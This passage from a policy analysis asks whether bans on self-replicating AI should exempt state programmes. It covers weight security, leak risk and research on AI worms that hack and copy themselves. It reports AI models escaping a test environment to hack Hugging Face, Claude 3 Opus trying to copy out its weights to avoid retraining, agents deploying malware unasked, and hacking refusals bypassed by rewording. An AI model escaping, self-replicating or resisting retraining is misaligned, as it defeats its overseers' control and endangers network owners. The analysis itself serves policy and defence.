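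Self-replication is not one of those five traits, but an AI that spreads by breaking into computers would have the hacking trait. An AI that copied itself onto servers it rented honestly might escape the ban if it had none of the traits and was not superintelligent. Few systems would be that limited. Reason objects that, by the sponsors' description, today's leading models already have at least two of the traits. If so, the bill would cover most of the models that somebody could turn into a replicating AI.

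### Whether a federal agency is a "person"

Whether the Sanders–Casar bill would bind the Pentagon depends heavily on the word "person". Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the bill was introduced, said that "no person or entity" could build superintelligence, which sounds broader than "no person", but the summary does not mention military or intelligence programmes either. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" and attacks OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta by name, so the sponsors seem to have been thinking about companies.

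American courts presume that "person" in a statute does not include the government. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 2019, when it ruled that the Postal Service was not a person who could use a particular procedure for challenging patents. But context can override the presumption. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped the telephones of alcohol smugglers, although a statute said that "no person" could intercept and reveal calls without the sender's permission. The government argued that Congress had not meant the ban to cover federal agents. The Court disagreed and threw out the evidence.

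Both rulings could affect how courts read S. 5493. A court might hold that the Defense Department is not a person and may own a banned system, or that the officials who develop or fund one are persons and face up to 20 years in prison. A ban meant to prevent human extinction gives a judge more reason than usual to read "no person" broadly. But judges are reluctant to find that Congress has restricted national defence without saying so.

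The sponsors of the superintelligence ban describe its prison terms as similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison suggests an exemption for the state, because the Atomic Energy Act forbids any person to make an atomic weapon except as provided in the section that authorizes the government's own weapons programme. If Congress followed this model, it would license a federal laboratory to build superintelligence and ban everyone else from building it.

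The sponsors also want the United States to seek agreements that would prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". China would be unlikely to sign an agreement that let the Pentagon build superintelligence, so the domestic bill could restrict the American government less than the treaty it was supposed to lead to.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who has the duty | State programmes |
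|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | AI that can copy itself without human approval and help | Nobody named; regulators would supervise developers | Silent, though the wording covers every system |
| Global Call, 2025 | Limits still to be negotiated, with replication as an example | Governments, which would hold AI providers to them | Silent on replication |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Countries that join | Bound |
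| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Release of large models outside the testing programme | Persons developing AI for commerce | Silent; in-house programmes probably not covered |
| Sanders–Casar, S. 5493 | Superintelligence and AI with a precursor trait | Persons | Unsettled |

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a third American proposal, from the Office of Rep. Sherman, lists self-replication as something to monitor and prevent. It would fund research into how to do that but would not prohibit anything, so there is nothing to exempt the state from.

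Drafters can specify in a few words whether a law covers the state. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines "person" to include a "governmental entity", although this matters mainly for victims, since the list of offences begins with "Whoever". According to a summary by the Office of Sen. Blackburn, one AI bill places duties on companies and other developers "including federal agencies". Neither S. 2938 nor the sponsors' summary of S. 5493 has a phrase like that.

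Legislators will have an opportunity to specify whether a ban applies to the government. Both Senate bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the Sanders–Casar bill long odds. Casar has already talked of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. Even a bill that short would need to specify whether the government is exempt.

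## Whether exempt state programmes would build replicating AI and lose it

A ban on replicating AI that did not clearly cover governments would leave them free to build what everyone else had to give up. The argument from EternalBlue against such a ban has four premises:

1. Exempt states would build replicating AI.
2. Some of them would fail to keep it.
3. Other people could use what escaped.
4. Defenders could not neutralise it in time.

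If all four are true, the exemption would undo much of the ban. All four were true of EternalBlue. The NSA built it and lost it, and others put it into two worms before enough computers had Microsoft's patch. AI might differ on any of these points, and governments may not want such a system at all.

### State work on AI for hacking

No programme to build replicating AI is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before the public heard of it. Governments do talk about using AI to break into computers and guard them. Most of the public record is American because the United States publishes budget requests and questions its generals in open hearings.

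The clearest example of a system already in daily use is mainly defensive. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people, in April 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, the command has 17 units of AI agents that search the Pentagon's own network every day, and other agents simulate attackers in exercises. The task force created and trained agents in about 45 days. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that people remained responsible for all risk.

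Eubank also said that the task force trains each agent for a particular job, "so there's no rogue things going on here", according to AFCEA, a military technology association. That is what the army intends, but it does not guarantee what the agents will do. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, its models got out of a test environment by themselves.

US Cyber Command, the military's main hacking force, was still piloting AI in April 2026. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that this was the first year the command had money set aside for AI. The command was trying out commercial models and building a system that lets its operators switch between models, including open ones from China. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into attack and defence. He spoke hypothetically of training a model "to go hack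 an entire country", but said the command would never release a tool that worked without human control.

The larger offensive ambitions are still plans. Cyber Command asked Congress for $138 million for AI in fiscal 2027, a rise of 2,660%, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The request covers intelligence gathering, attack and defence. The percentage makes the programme sound bigger than it is, because the previous year's figure was only $5 million, according to Bordoloi's *US Cyber Command Seeks Major AI Funding Boost to Strengthen Cyber Operations* (2026). The command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), but this total doesn't show how many used AI.

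Cyber Command and the NSA also have a joint task force studying how to put commercial models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. By April the NSA had access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's hacking model. A senior NSA official would not tell Defense One (2026) which models the agency uses. "Access" could mean that the agency sends questions to a company's servers or that it runs a copy on its own servers, and only in the second case could somebody steal the model file from the agency.

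Contractors are involved too. Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) reported that Twenty had signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million to help the military automate break-ins. Its chief executive said in Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026) that its founders wanted "to industrialize cyber warfare". Twenty has not said what AI it uses. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it is probably not training a leading model of its own, because that takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware and Twenty has raised $138 million in total.

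Much less is public about other countries. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Sutton (2026), told a House committee that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in their cyber operations. She was also arguing for the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced AI quickly, so she had a reason to stress the threat.

None of these programmes has replication as its stated goal, but some may come close to building replicating AI anyway. A system counts as replicating AI if it is able to copy itself, and Air and colleagues found that ability in existing models. An army that runs a hacking agent on its own servers may therefore have a replicating AI unintentionally. An agent whose model the army reaches through a company's website is less likely to count, because it cannot read the model's files and so cannot copy them.

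If the army's agent uses an open model, a leak would matter less, since anyone can already download the weights. A thief would gain much more from a closed model running on a classified network, or from a model that an agency had trained on records of its own break-ins. The first premise therefore matters only for systems better than what the public already has.

### Why a state might want copies, and why it might not

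Spies normally control a break-in remotely over a network connection, so the operation stops if the target's network has no link to the internet or its defenders cut the link. A replicating AI that had already got inside could carry on, looking for the next machine, finding a flaw in it and following its orders without further contact with its owner.

States have wanted something like this before. Stuxnet, a worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Most specialists attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has admitted it. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran but did them little harm, because its payload activated only when it detected the plant's particular equipment.

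Replicating AI is a clumsy replacement for a worm like Stuxnet, because a leading model needs powerful chips that the computers in a typical ministry do not have. For most spying, an agent that stays on an agency's own servers is the better tool. It can control a thousand hacked machines without copying itself to any of them, and its operators can switch it off. The military case for replication is strongest for isolated networks with a lot of computing power, such as a rival's data centre. Few targets are like that, but they would matter a great deal to generals.

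Governments may build replicating AI because they fear that their rivals will, and they cannot easily tell whether a rival has done so. An exemption for states makes this fear worse, because each government knows that the others may lawfully build such AI. Eubank explained the army's work on AI by saying "we should stay ahead of everybody else". A treaty that bound governments would weaken this motive, but only as far as they could check one another's compliance.

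The most respectable reason for a state to build replicating AI is defensive study. A government that wants to know whether its power grid would survive an attack by replicating AI needs something to test the grid against. Army Cyber Command already uses AI agents to play the attacker. Many people who would never support building a weapon would support such tests. But a realistic test needs replicating AI as capable as the weapon, and it would be just as valuable to a thief.

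The main reason for a state not to build replicating AI is that it could spread back to the state's own country. NotPetya, for example, damaged companies in Russia, the country blamed for it. The owner of an ordinary worm can protect itself beforehand by fixing the flaw the worm uses, but that won't work with an AI that finds new flaws as it spreads. The owner could instruct the AI to stay inside one country, but networks cross borders and the AI might misjudge where it was. A commander who has to account for the effect on hospitals would find it very hard to approve such a weapon.

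These dangers are a much stronger reason not to release a replicating AI than not to own one. Novotny ruled out releasing a tool that humans don't control, but not building one, testing it or keeping it in reserve. He was also describing the command's policy, which later commanders can change.

Cost will keep the number of owners small. Cyber Command's entire budget request for AI would not pay for the hardware to train a leading model, so even the American military will probably get its best models from companies. A ban on private development would cut off that supply unless the exemption also covered the state's suppliers. Smaller states would have to rely on open models or theft.

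The first premise is probably true in the form the argument requires. At least one exempt state would eventually have a replicating AI better than anything public, most likely as a by-product of developing hacking agents for other reasons. A programme to build an AI that spreads freely is much less likely and may never exist.

### What it takes to keep model weights secret

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the best-known study of the second premise, draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing a password, bribing an employee or staging an armed break-in, and reports that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that each could probably stop.

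| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, a second proof of identity at login |
| 2 | Most professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
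| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access |

An exempt state's programme would need level 5, because other states would be the most likely to try to steal from it. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach that level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the measures for level 3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

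Researchers have since worked out the top level in more detail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at a standard for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead author, Nevo, proposes a national effort to reach it. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) still called protecting weights from top-tier adversaries "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, the speaker said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own laptops, which would fail level 2. A government laboratory would probably be stricter, but the NSA also had strict rules, and Nghia Pho still took its secrets home for about five years.

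### Why weights are easier to guard than exploits

Model weights are easier to guard than exploits mainly because they are much larger. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, as RAND notes, while an exploit may take up a megabyte or less. Suppose an agency's hardware lets data leave its most secure room at no more than one megabit per second. Staff outside the room would hardly notice the limit, because a page of text is tiny. A one-megabyte exploit would get out in eight seconds, but a terabyte of weights would take about three months, which gives the guards plenty of time to notice. Some of RAND's specialists thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious nuisance for legitimate users.

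Size is much less of an obstacle to someone with physical access. A portable drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, and a fast one can copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes. Peter Williams used a portable device to take Trenchant's exploits off an isolated network, and he could have taken a model the same way if he had had the same access to it. RAND's fourth security level therefore bans personal devices near the weights, and the fifth is meant to stop even authorized staff from leaving with large amounts of data.

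The number of people with access should also be easier to limit for an AI model's file than for an exploit. An operator who attacks a computer with an exploit needs a copy of it or of a program that contains it. Somebody who uses an AI model only needs to send it instructions and read the answers, so hundreds of analysts could work with a model while only a few administrators had access to the file. Some of RAND's specialists insisted on limiting access to a number of people in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible.

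The know-how behind a model is harder to guard than the model itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that an employee can pass on some techniques in a brief conversation. Someone who learned from a state laboratory how to make an AI replicate more reliably might be able to apply the method to a decent open model without having the laboratory's weights.

Using contractors removes some of these advantages. If a company trains a model and an agency runs it, at least two organizations have the file, and a cloud provider may have a third copy. Strong security at the agency does not protect the company's copy, and RAND lists less secure copies as one route to theft. A June 2026 memo told the defence secretary and the NSA's director to work with companies to prevent the theft of advanced models, according to Government Executive (2026).

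All this assumes that the weights stay on the agency's servers. An agent that attacks from those servers sends the target only commands and perhaps an exploit. Defenders who record the attack may learn the exploit, as Buckeye probably did, but not the weights. A replicating AI also has to send its weights, since they are most of what it copies. If an agency released one into a rival's data centre, engineers who noticed a machine behaving strangely could disconnect it and find the whole model on its disk or in its memory. Encrypting the weights would not help much, because a copy has to decrypt them to run, so the key would be on the same machine.

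The second premise is therefore close to certain for a state that uses replicating AI against a competent enemy. The more widely the AI spreads, the more chances there are to capture it. If a state only studies the AI on isolated machines, whether it loses its copy depends on its security and staff, and a small programme might keep its copy safe for decades.

### Secrets that governments have kept

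Governments sometimes keep secrets for decades. About 10,000 people at Bletchley Park helped Britain read German messages during the Second World War, and the public did not learn of it until 1974. Several states have had working nuclear weapon designs since the 1940s or 1950s, and no such design is known to have reached criminals. If governments can protect these secrets, they could perhaps protect a replicating AI.

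But nuclear designs have leaked to other states. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. In 2004 Libya handed over a Chinese warhead design it had bought from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Libya never built the bomb, partly because it lacked the enriched uranium. So the record on nuclear weapons is due partly to secrecy but much more to the difficulty of making fissile material. The nearest equivalent for a stolen AI is the computing power to run it, which is far easier to get than enriched uranium.

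A bomb also destroys itself when it explodes, so using it does not give the enemy a working copy. Bletchley Park could likewise use its machines without sending them to Germany. A replicating AI that a state kept for study would resemble these secrets fairly closely, but one that it used would resemble EternalBlue, except that every successful attack would leave the complete system behind.

### Leaks from private laboratories

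No leading AI company is publicly known to have had its closed weights stolen in 2025 or 2026. That is only partly reassuring, because skilled intruders often stay hidden for years, and RAND's government interviewees said the public never hears of most attacks by top state hackers. In the known incidents, people used or imitated a restricted model without taking its weights.

A small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model's restricted release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed the access two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Someone who worked for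 an Anthropic contractor seems to have helped. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

The group reportedly had not used Mythos for attacks. It never had the weights, so Anthropic could end its access by closing the route it had used. But the incident shows how quickly a restriction can fail when many outsiders share access. Anthropic had approved about 50 organizations, and the security executive David Lindner estimated that thousands of people there could probably use the model. He told a reporter that a leak "was bound to happen" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). He also said that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was the ease of the first breach.

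Outsiders can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that the NSA, the FBI and CISA had warned in September 2026 of aggressive distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies accused six firms of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A secret model on an isolated network is much safer from distillation because outsiders can't send it questions.

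On this evidence, private laboratories may well leak more than states, because their models have to be online to earn money. The earlier known leaks of advanced weights, from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024, also came from private developers. The NSA and the CIA have suffered serious breaches, but nobody has publicly shown that a government lost the weights of an advanced model. Governments have also had far fewer such models to lose.

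Government laboratories can be safer than companies, which is a good reason to ban private development of replicating AI but does little to justify exempting states. Without the exemption there would be no state programme, so even a safer laboratory can add a risk that a full ban would remove.

Invented numbers show how large that risk could be. Suppose ten companies each have a 3% chance per year of losing the weights of a replicating AI, and five governments each have a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in ten years is

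1 − 0.97^100 × 0.99^50

or about 97%, because the ten companies have a hundred company-years in which to avoid a loss and the five governments have fifty. A ban that exempts the governments removes the companies' part and lowers the chance to about 40%. A ban that everyone obeys lowers it to zero. In this example, the exemption would give back about two-fifths of the protection that a full ban would provide.

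The 1% yearly risk of loss for each government may be too low. The known mass thefts of hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA imply a rate of roughly 6% a year for each agency, and at that rate the five governments would have a 95% chance of at least one loss in ten years. Weights are easier to guard than exploits, so 6% is probably too high for a programme that never sends its AI onto anyone else's network. The overall risk also depends on how many exempt governments have a replicating AI. If only one did, and its yearly risk was 1%, the chance of a loss in ten years would be about 10%.

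## What others could do with a leaked replicating AI

A leaked replicating AI would do little harm if the people who obtained it could not run it, or if defenders could remove its copies as fast as it made them. Neither limit applied to EternalBlue, which ran on ordinary computers and became public before many owners had installed the patch. Since 2024 researchers have tested fairly thoroughly whether AI can copy itself, but they have hardly tested whether the copies would survive attempts to remove them.

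An AI that spreads by itself has to copy its files to another computer and start them there. It also has to obtain enough computing power to run the copy, which not every machine has. Finally, some copies have to keep running while administrators hunt for them.

### The first tests

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI agents, built on open models from Meta and Alibaba, had made copies of themselves. The university's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports the same ability in 11 of 32 systems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models and judged the risk of self-replication minimal.

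Air and colleagues point out that the agents in the follow-up already had access to the computer they copied themselves onto. The agents did roughly what a technician does when moving software to a new server. The 2024 paper's warning that AIs might "form an AI species" goes far beyond that evidence. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study of tiny models that rebuild themselves from a written description, also says that this kind of copying does not lead to Darwinian evolution, because a copied file is identical to the original. A leaked model's weights would stay the same from copy to copy unless somebody retrained them.

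In April 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides replication into 20 families of tasks. They cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere, and persisting. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time would meet it. RepliBench also scored each task separately, and an agent with an even chance at each of four consecutive steps would complete all four only once in 16 attempts on average.

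The institute later reported that success in its own replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

### Hacking and copying together

In May 2026 Air and colleagues tested the break-in and the copying together. Each agent received a single prompt that named a target server running a flawed website. It had to find the flaw, use it to get a password, and copy over a model and its harness, the application code that turns a model into an agent. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), left a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs (33%), not counting runs in which it refused the task.

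Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but neither copied itself. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have those models' weights, so the researchers gave the agents a Qwen model to install instead. The results still show how well a leading model would copy itself if it had access to its own weights.

Some models were better at breaking in than at leaving a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two, mostly because it failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, left a working copy in 29 of 36 runs.

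In the longest test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the copy there hacked a machine in Finland, and the next copy reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped it. However, they had made the task easier by giving every target a suitable chip, a simple flaw, and a password stored where real websites rarely keep one.

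Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a worm that finds its own targets. They released it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and put a running copy of its harness on 20.4.

The vulnerabilities the researchers planted included the one that EternalBlue exploits. The worm could also use three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended. It read their published descriptions and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

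These results have two large qualifications. Every machine on the network had at least one planted vulnerability, whereas a real company would have many machines without an easy way in. In the main runs, all the copies also used a pool of chips that the researchers supplied, so the worm did not have to install the model itself. Guan and colleagues tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

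### Finding enough computing power

A thief can rent computing power. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, a price criminals could easily afford. Copies that spread on their own have to find GPUs on hacked machines, and few internet-reachable servers have suitable ones. Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

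Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoids this obstacle because a copy on a machine without a GPU sends its queries to a copy on a machine with one. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network counted as GPU machines, but the worm could use the others to look for further targets.

A leaked AI could also run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026) report in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that, in Anthropic's experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters managed to start running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, according to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. The larger model produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or about 18 words a minute. If planning one break-in took 100,000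 tokens (an invented figure), the boxes would need about three days.

In another experiment, GLM-5.2, a much stronger open model, spread to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits of that test: GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it, and the devices accepted connections without a login. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiments showed "no self-replication, no hacking and no agency".

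Kurtzer is right that the devices did not need hacking and that GLM-5.2 did not move itself onto them. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that nobody yet has a complete replicator of this kind. They expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continued at its past rate, and thought small replicators might be possible soon after. Even then, they expected the number of copies to take days to double.

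Leading models are much harder to spread. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes a security specialist who thinks nothing as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could currently replicate, because such a model needs too much hardware. This considerably weakens the comparison with EternalBlue, because the models most worth stealing are usually the largest and can run on the fewest machines.

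Losing the harness could be more dangerous than losing the model weights. Guan and colleagues used an unmodified open model from 2025, and they credit the worm's success mainly to the harness, which gives the model the right information at each step. A harness is ordinary code, small enough to copy out of a guarded network in seconds. A thief could combine a state's harness with an open model, much as the makers of WannaCry combined EternalBlue with their own ransomware. The thief would then not need the state's own weights, which are harder to steal because they are so large.

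### Surviving removal

None of the 2026 experiments included administrators who were trying to remove the copies. Guan and colleagues ran no antivirus software on their test network and deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. But the worm rewrote its own code several times to get past local security controls, although nobody had told it to.

Replicating AI is conspicuous. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to transfer over a fully used one-gigabit connection, and a running copy keeps a GPU busy. Specialists who spoke to Live Science expected a well-monitored company to notice such traffic. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine at organizations that work with AI, and that their agents moved the files in several ways. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the security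 company Mandiant put the median time to detect an intrusion at 10 days in 2024. But Mandiant's figure covers all kinds of intrusion, and many intruders leave far fewer traces than a program that occupies a GPU.

These systems are also slow, which helps defenders. Guan and colleagues' worm took about five days to reach half of a small network where every machine was vulnerable, because it had to query its model hundreds of times for each target. WannaCry spread around the world in hours. Faster chips and more efficient models would shorten that time for AI worms.

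Removing one copy does little if the others can infect the cleaned machine again. The worm has no central server to switch off, and the copies share passwords and can take over one another's work. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing networks so that each machine can reach only the few others it needs, and checking the user's authorization for every request. The same measures would have limited NotPetya. They work whichever flaw the attacker finds, but they take much longer to introduce than a patch.

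### Exploit and model compared

The table compares EternalBlue with a replicating AI that has leaked along with its harness.

| Property | EternalBlue | Leaked replicating AI | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one patch end its usefulness? | Yes, on every machine that has the patch | No, it can try other flaws | Strengthens it |
| Hardware needed | Practically any computer | At least one good GPU, and many for a leading model | Weakens it |
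| Skill the new user needs | Little to run it, more to build a worm | Enough to set up an AI server, then plain instructions | Changes it little |
| Does it find fresh vulnerabilities? | No | Yes, if the model is good enough | Strengthens it |
| Can anyone recall it? | No | No, though cloud companies can cut off copies on rented machines | Weakens it slightly |

A hospital facing a replicating AI would have to fix every flaw that the AI could find and use, including weak passwords and badly configured software, for which no maker issues a patch. Guan and colleagues' worm was slightly better at recognizing such weaknesses than catalogued vulnerabilities. Defenders can use similar AI to search their own networks first, which would help organizations with the staff to act on the results. Hospitals that did not install the one patch against WannaCry would probably struggle to fix a list of fifty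 problems.

Someone who obtained a leaked replicating AI would need different skills from the makers of WannaCry, because the AI already spreads by itself. They could change its target or payload by changing its instructions. Safety training is a weak obstacle even if the user leaves it in place. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen models often refused to hack, but rewording the task got around many of the refusals.

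Free alternatives would catch up with a leaked AI, though patches would not make it obsolete. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, a closed model released in March 2026. If open models stay that close, a state's leaked model would give criminals capabilities they couldn't get elsewhere for perhaps a few months. After that, they could have done similar damage without the leak, so the state exemption would be responsible for much less of it.

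People other than the owner could use a leaked replicating AI, at least from rented machines. It is much less certain whether defenders could neutralize it in time. They would have no single patch to rely on, but the AI would be slower and more conspicuous than WannaCry. Nobody has measured which difference matters more.

### A system that leaves without a thief

EternalBlue stayed on the NSA's computers until a person took it, but a replicating AI might leave by itself. Suppose a laboratory releases one into a copy of the power grid's network and orders it to reach as many machines as possible, but a technician has forgotten to disconnect one cable to the outside. The AI could spread through that cable without aiming to escape, because the machines outside also count towards its goal.

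In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models had been looking for the test answers. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. As of 29 July, OpenAI had not reported that any of the models copied itself. It deactivated the unreleased prototype involved, but this would not have stopped the prototype if it had left copies on other companies' machines.

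An AI could also try to leave for its own reasons. Air and colleagues summarize an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. But the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its own tests up to 2025. The behaviour seems to need a strong prompt or an unusual situation.

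More recent findings are less reassuring. The podcaster Wiblin describes a report by METR, an organization that tests AI, on how four leading companies use unreleased models internally. METR concluded that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small operations inside a company without its permission. In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of Claude with conflicting tasks used self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The malware was ordinary code that did not contain the model, but nobody had asked the agents to write it.

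Safeguards against dishonest staff do nothing to stop an AI that copies itself out. Limits on outgoing data still help, because a terabyte of weights has to pass through the same connection whether a person or the AI sends it. They would help less if the AI used a public model. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent decided on its own to download the weights from Hugging Face, so it only had to copy the harness from the first machine.

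Guan and colleagues designed their laboratory with this danger in mind. After they saw the worm change its own code, they assumed it might disable any safeguard inside the test machines. They enforced the limits from the host computers, which the worm could not reach, and did not rely on the worm's own records of where it had been. This worked, but a laboratory testing a stronger model would need more layers of protection, and one testing defences on real equipment might struggle to keep the controls out of reach.

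### From leak to containment

States have reasons to support such research. Canada's defence research agency was a partner in one of the grants that funded Guan and colleagues' study. The team restricts access to the worm's code, and the University of Toronto is working out how vetted researchers could request it.

Suppose a laboratory run by an exempt government builds a replicating AI to test the power grid. The weights take up 400 gigabytes and the harness a few megabytes. An administrator sells both to a broker, who sells them to a criminal group. This first stage assumes one person can reach the files and leave with them, as the manager of an exploit contractor did for three years.

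The group then rents eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost $20 to $32 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. The group replaces the laboratory's instructions with its own and adds ransomware. This works only if the rental company doesn't check what its customers run or fails to recognize it.

How the AI spreads depends on whether hacked networks contain enough GPUs, and few companies have eight good ones idle. The group could keep the large model on its rented machines and have the copies send their queries there, but the rental company could then stop the whole outbreak by closing one account, much as registering a web address stopped WannaCry. Instead, the group puts a small open model into the harness so that each GPU machine can run its own copy. This makes the AI less capable, and the attack no longer uses the laboratory's secret weights.

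A company could notice unexplained transfers of 50 gigabytes and a busy GPU, and report them, but only if someone was monitoring its systems. A university with hundreds of researchers running AI models might not notice for weeks.

The government could now help more than anyone else, because its laboratory knows how the harness behaves. The laboratory can run its own copy against common software and list the flaws the harness tends to find, so that network owners can fix those first. But this only works if the laboratory knows its code has leaked and the government is willing to admit it. The NSA warned Microsoft about one flaw in private, but a useful warning about a replicating AI would have to reach thousands of network owners, so it would be very hard to keep secret.

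Containment then depends on whether owners remove copies faster than the AI makes them. Let *b* be the number of new copies that each copy makes per day, and *c* the fraction of copies that owners remove per day. If both stay constant, *N* copies become

*N* × e^((*b* − *c*)*t*)

after *t* days. If the number would double every three days without any removals, *b* is about 0.23. Suppose there are 1,000 copies when the warning goes out.

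| Average time before removal | Removed per day (*c*) | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Never removed | 0 | About 1 million |
| 10 days | 0.10 | About 51,000 |
| 3 days | 0.33 | Fewer than 50 |

The outbreak shrinks if owners find and remove copies within 4.3 days on average. The calculation assumes that cleaned machines stay clean and that the AI never runs short of targets. The second assumption makes the larger totals too high, because growth slows as vulnerable GPU machines run out. In Guan and colleagues' tests, the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off.

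Removing the last copy would not end the danger, because the group would still have the harness. The group could change whatever had led to the AI's detection, add a newer open model and release the AI again.

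## Options for a ban: keeping, narrowing or closing the state exemption

A government that bans self-replicating AI could exempt its own agencies, apply the ban to them in full, or allow them some work under conditions. States have tried versions of these options for chemical and biological weapons, with mixed results.

### The case for an exemption

Defenders need to study the attacks they may face. Guan and colleagues tested their AI worm in a laboratory, which would have been a crime under a ban without exceptions. But they work at a university, so their example supports an exemption for licensed research more than one for states, since a government could license a university without licensing its own army.

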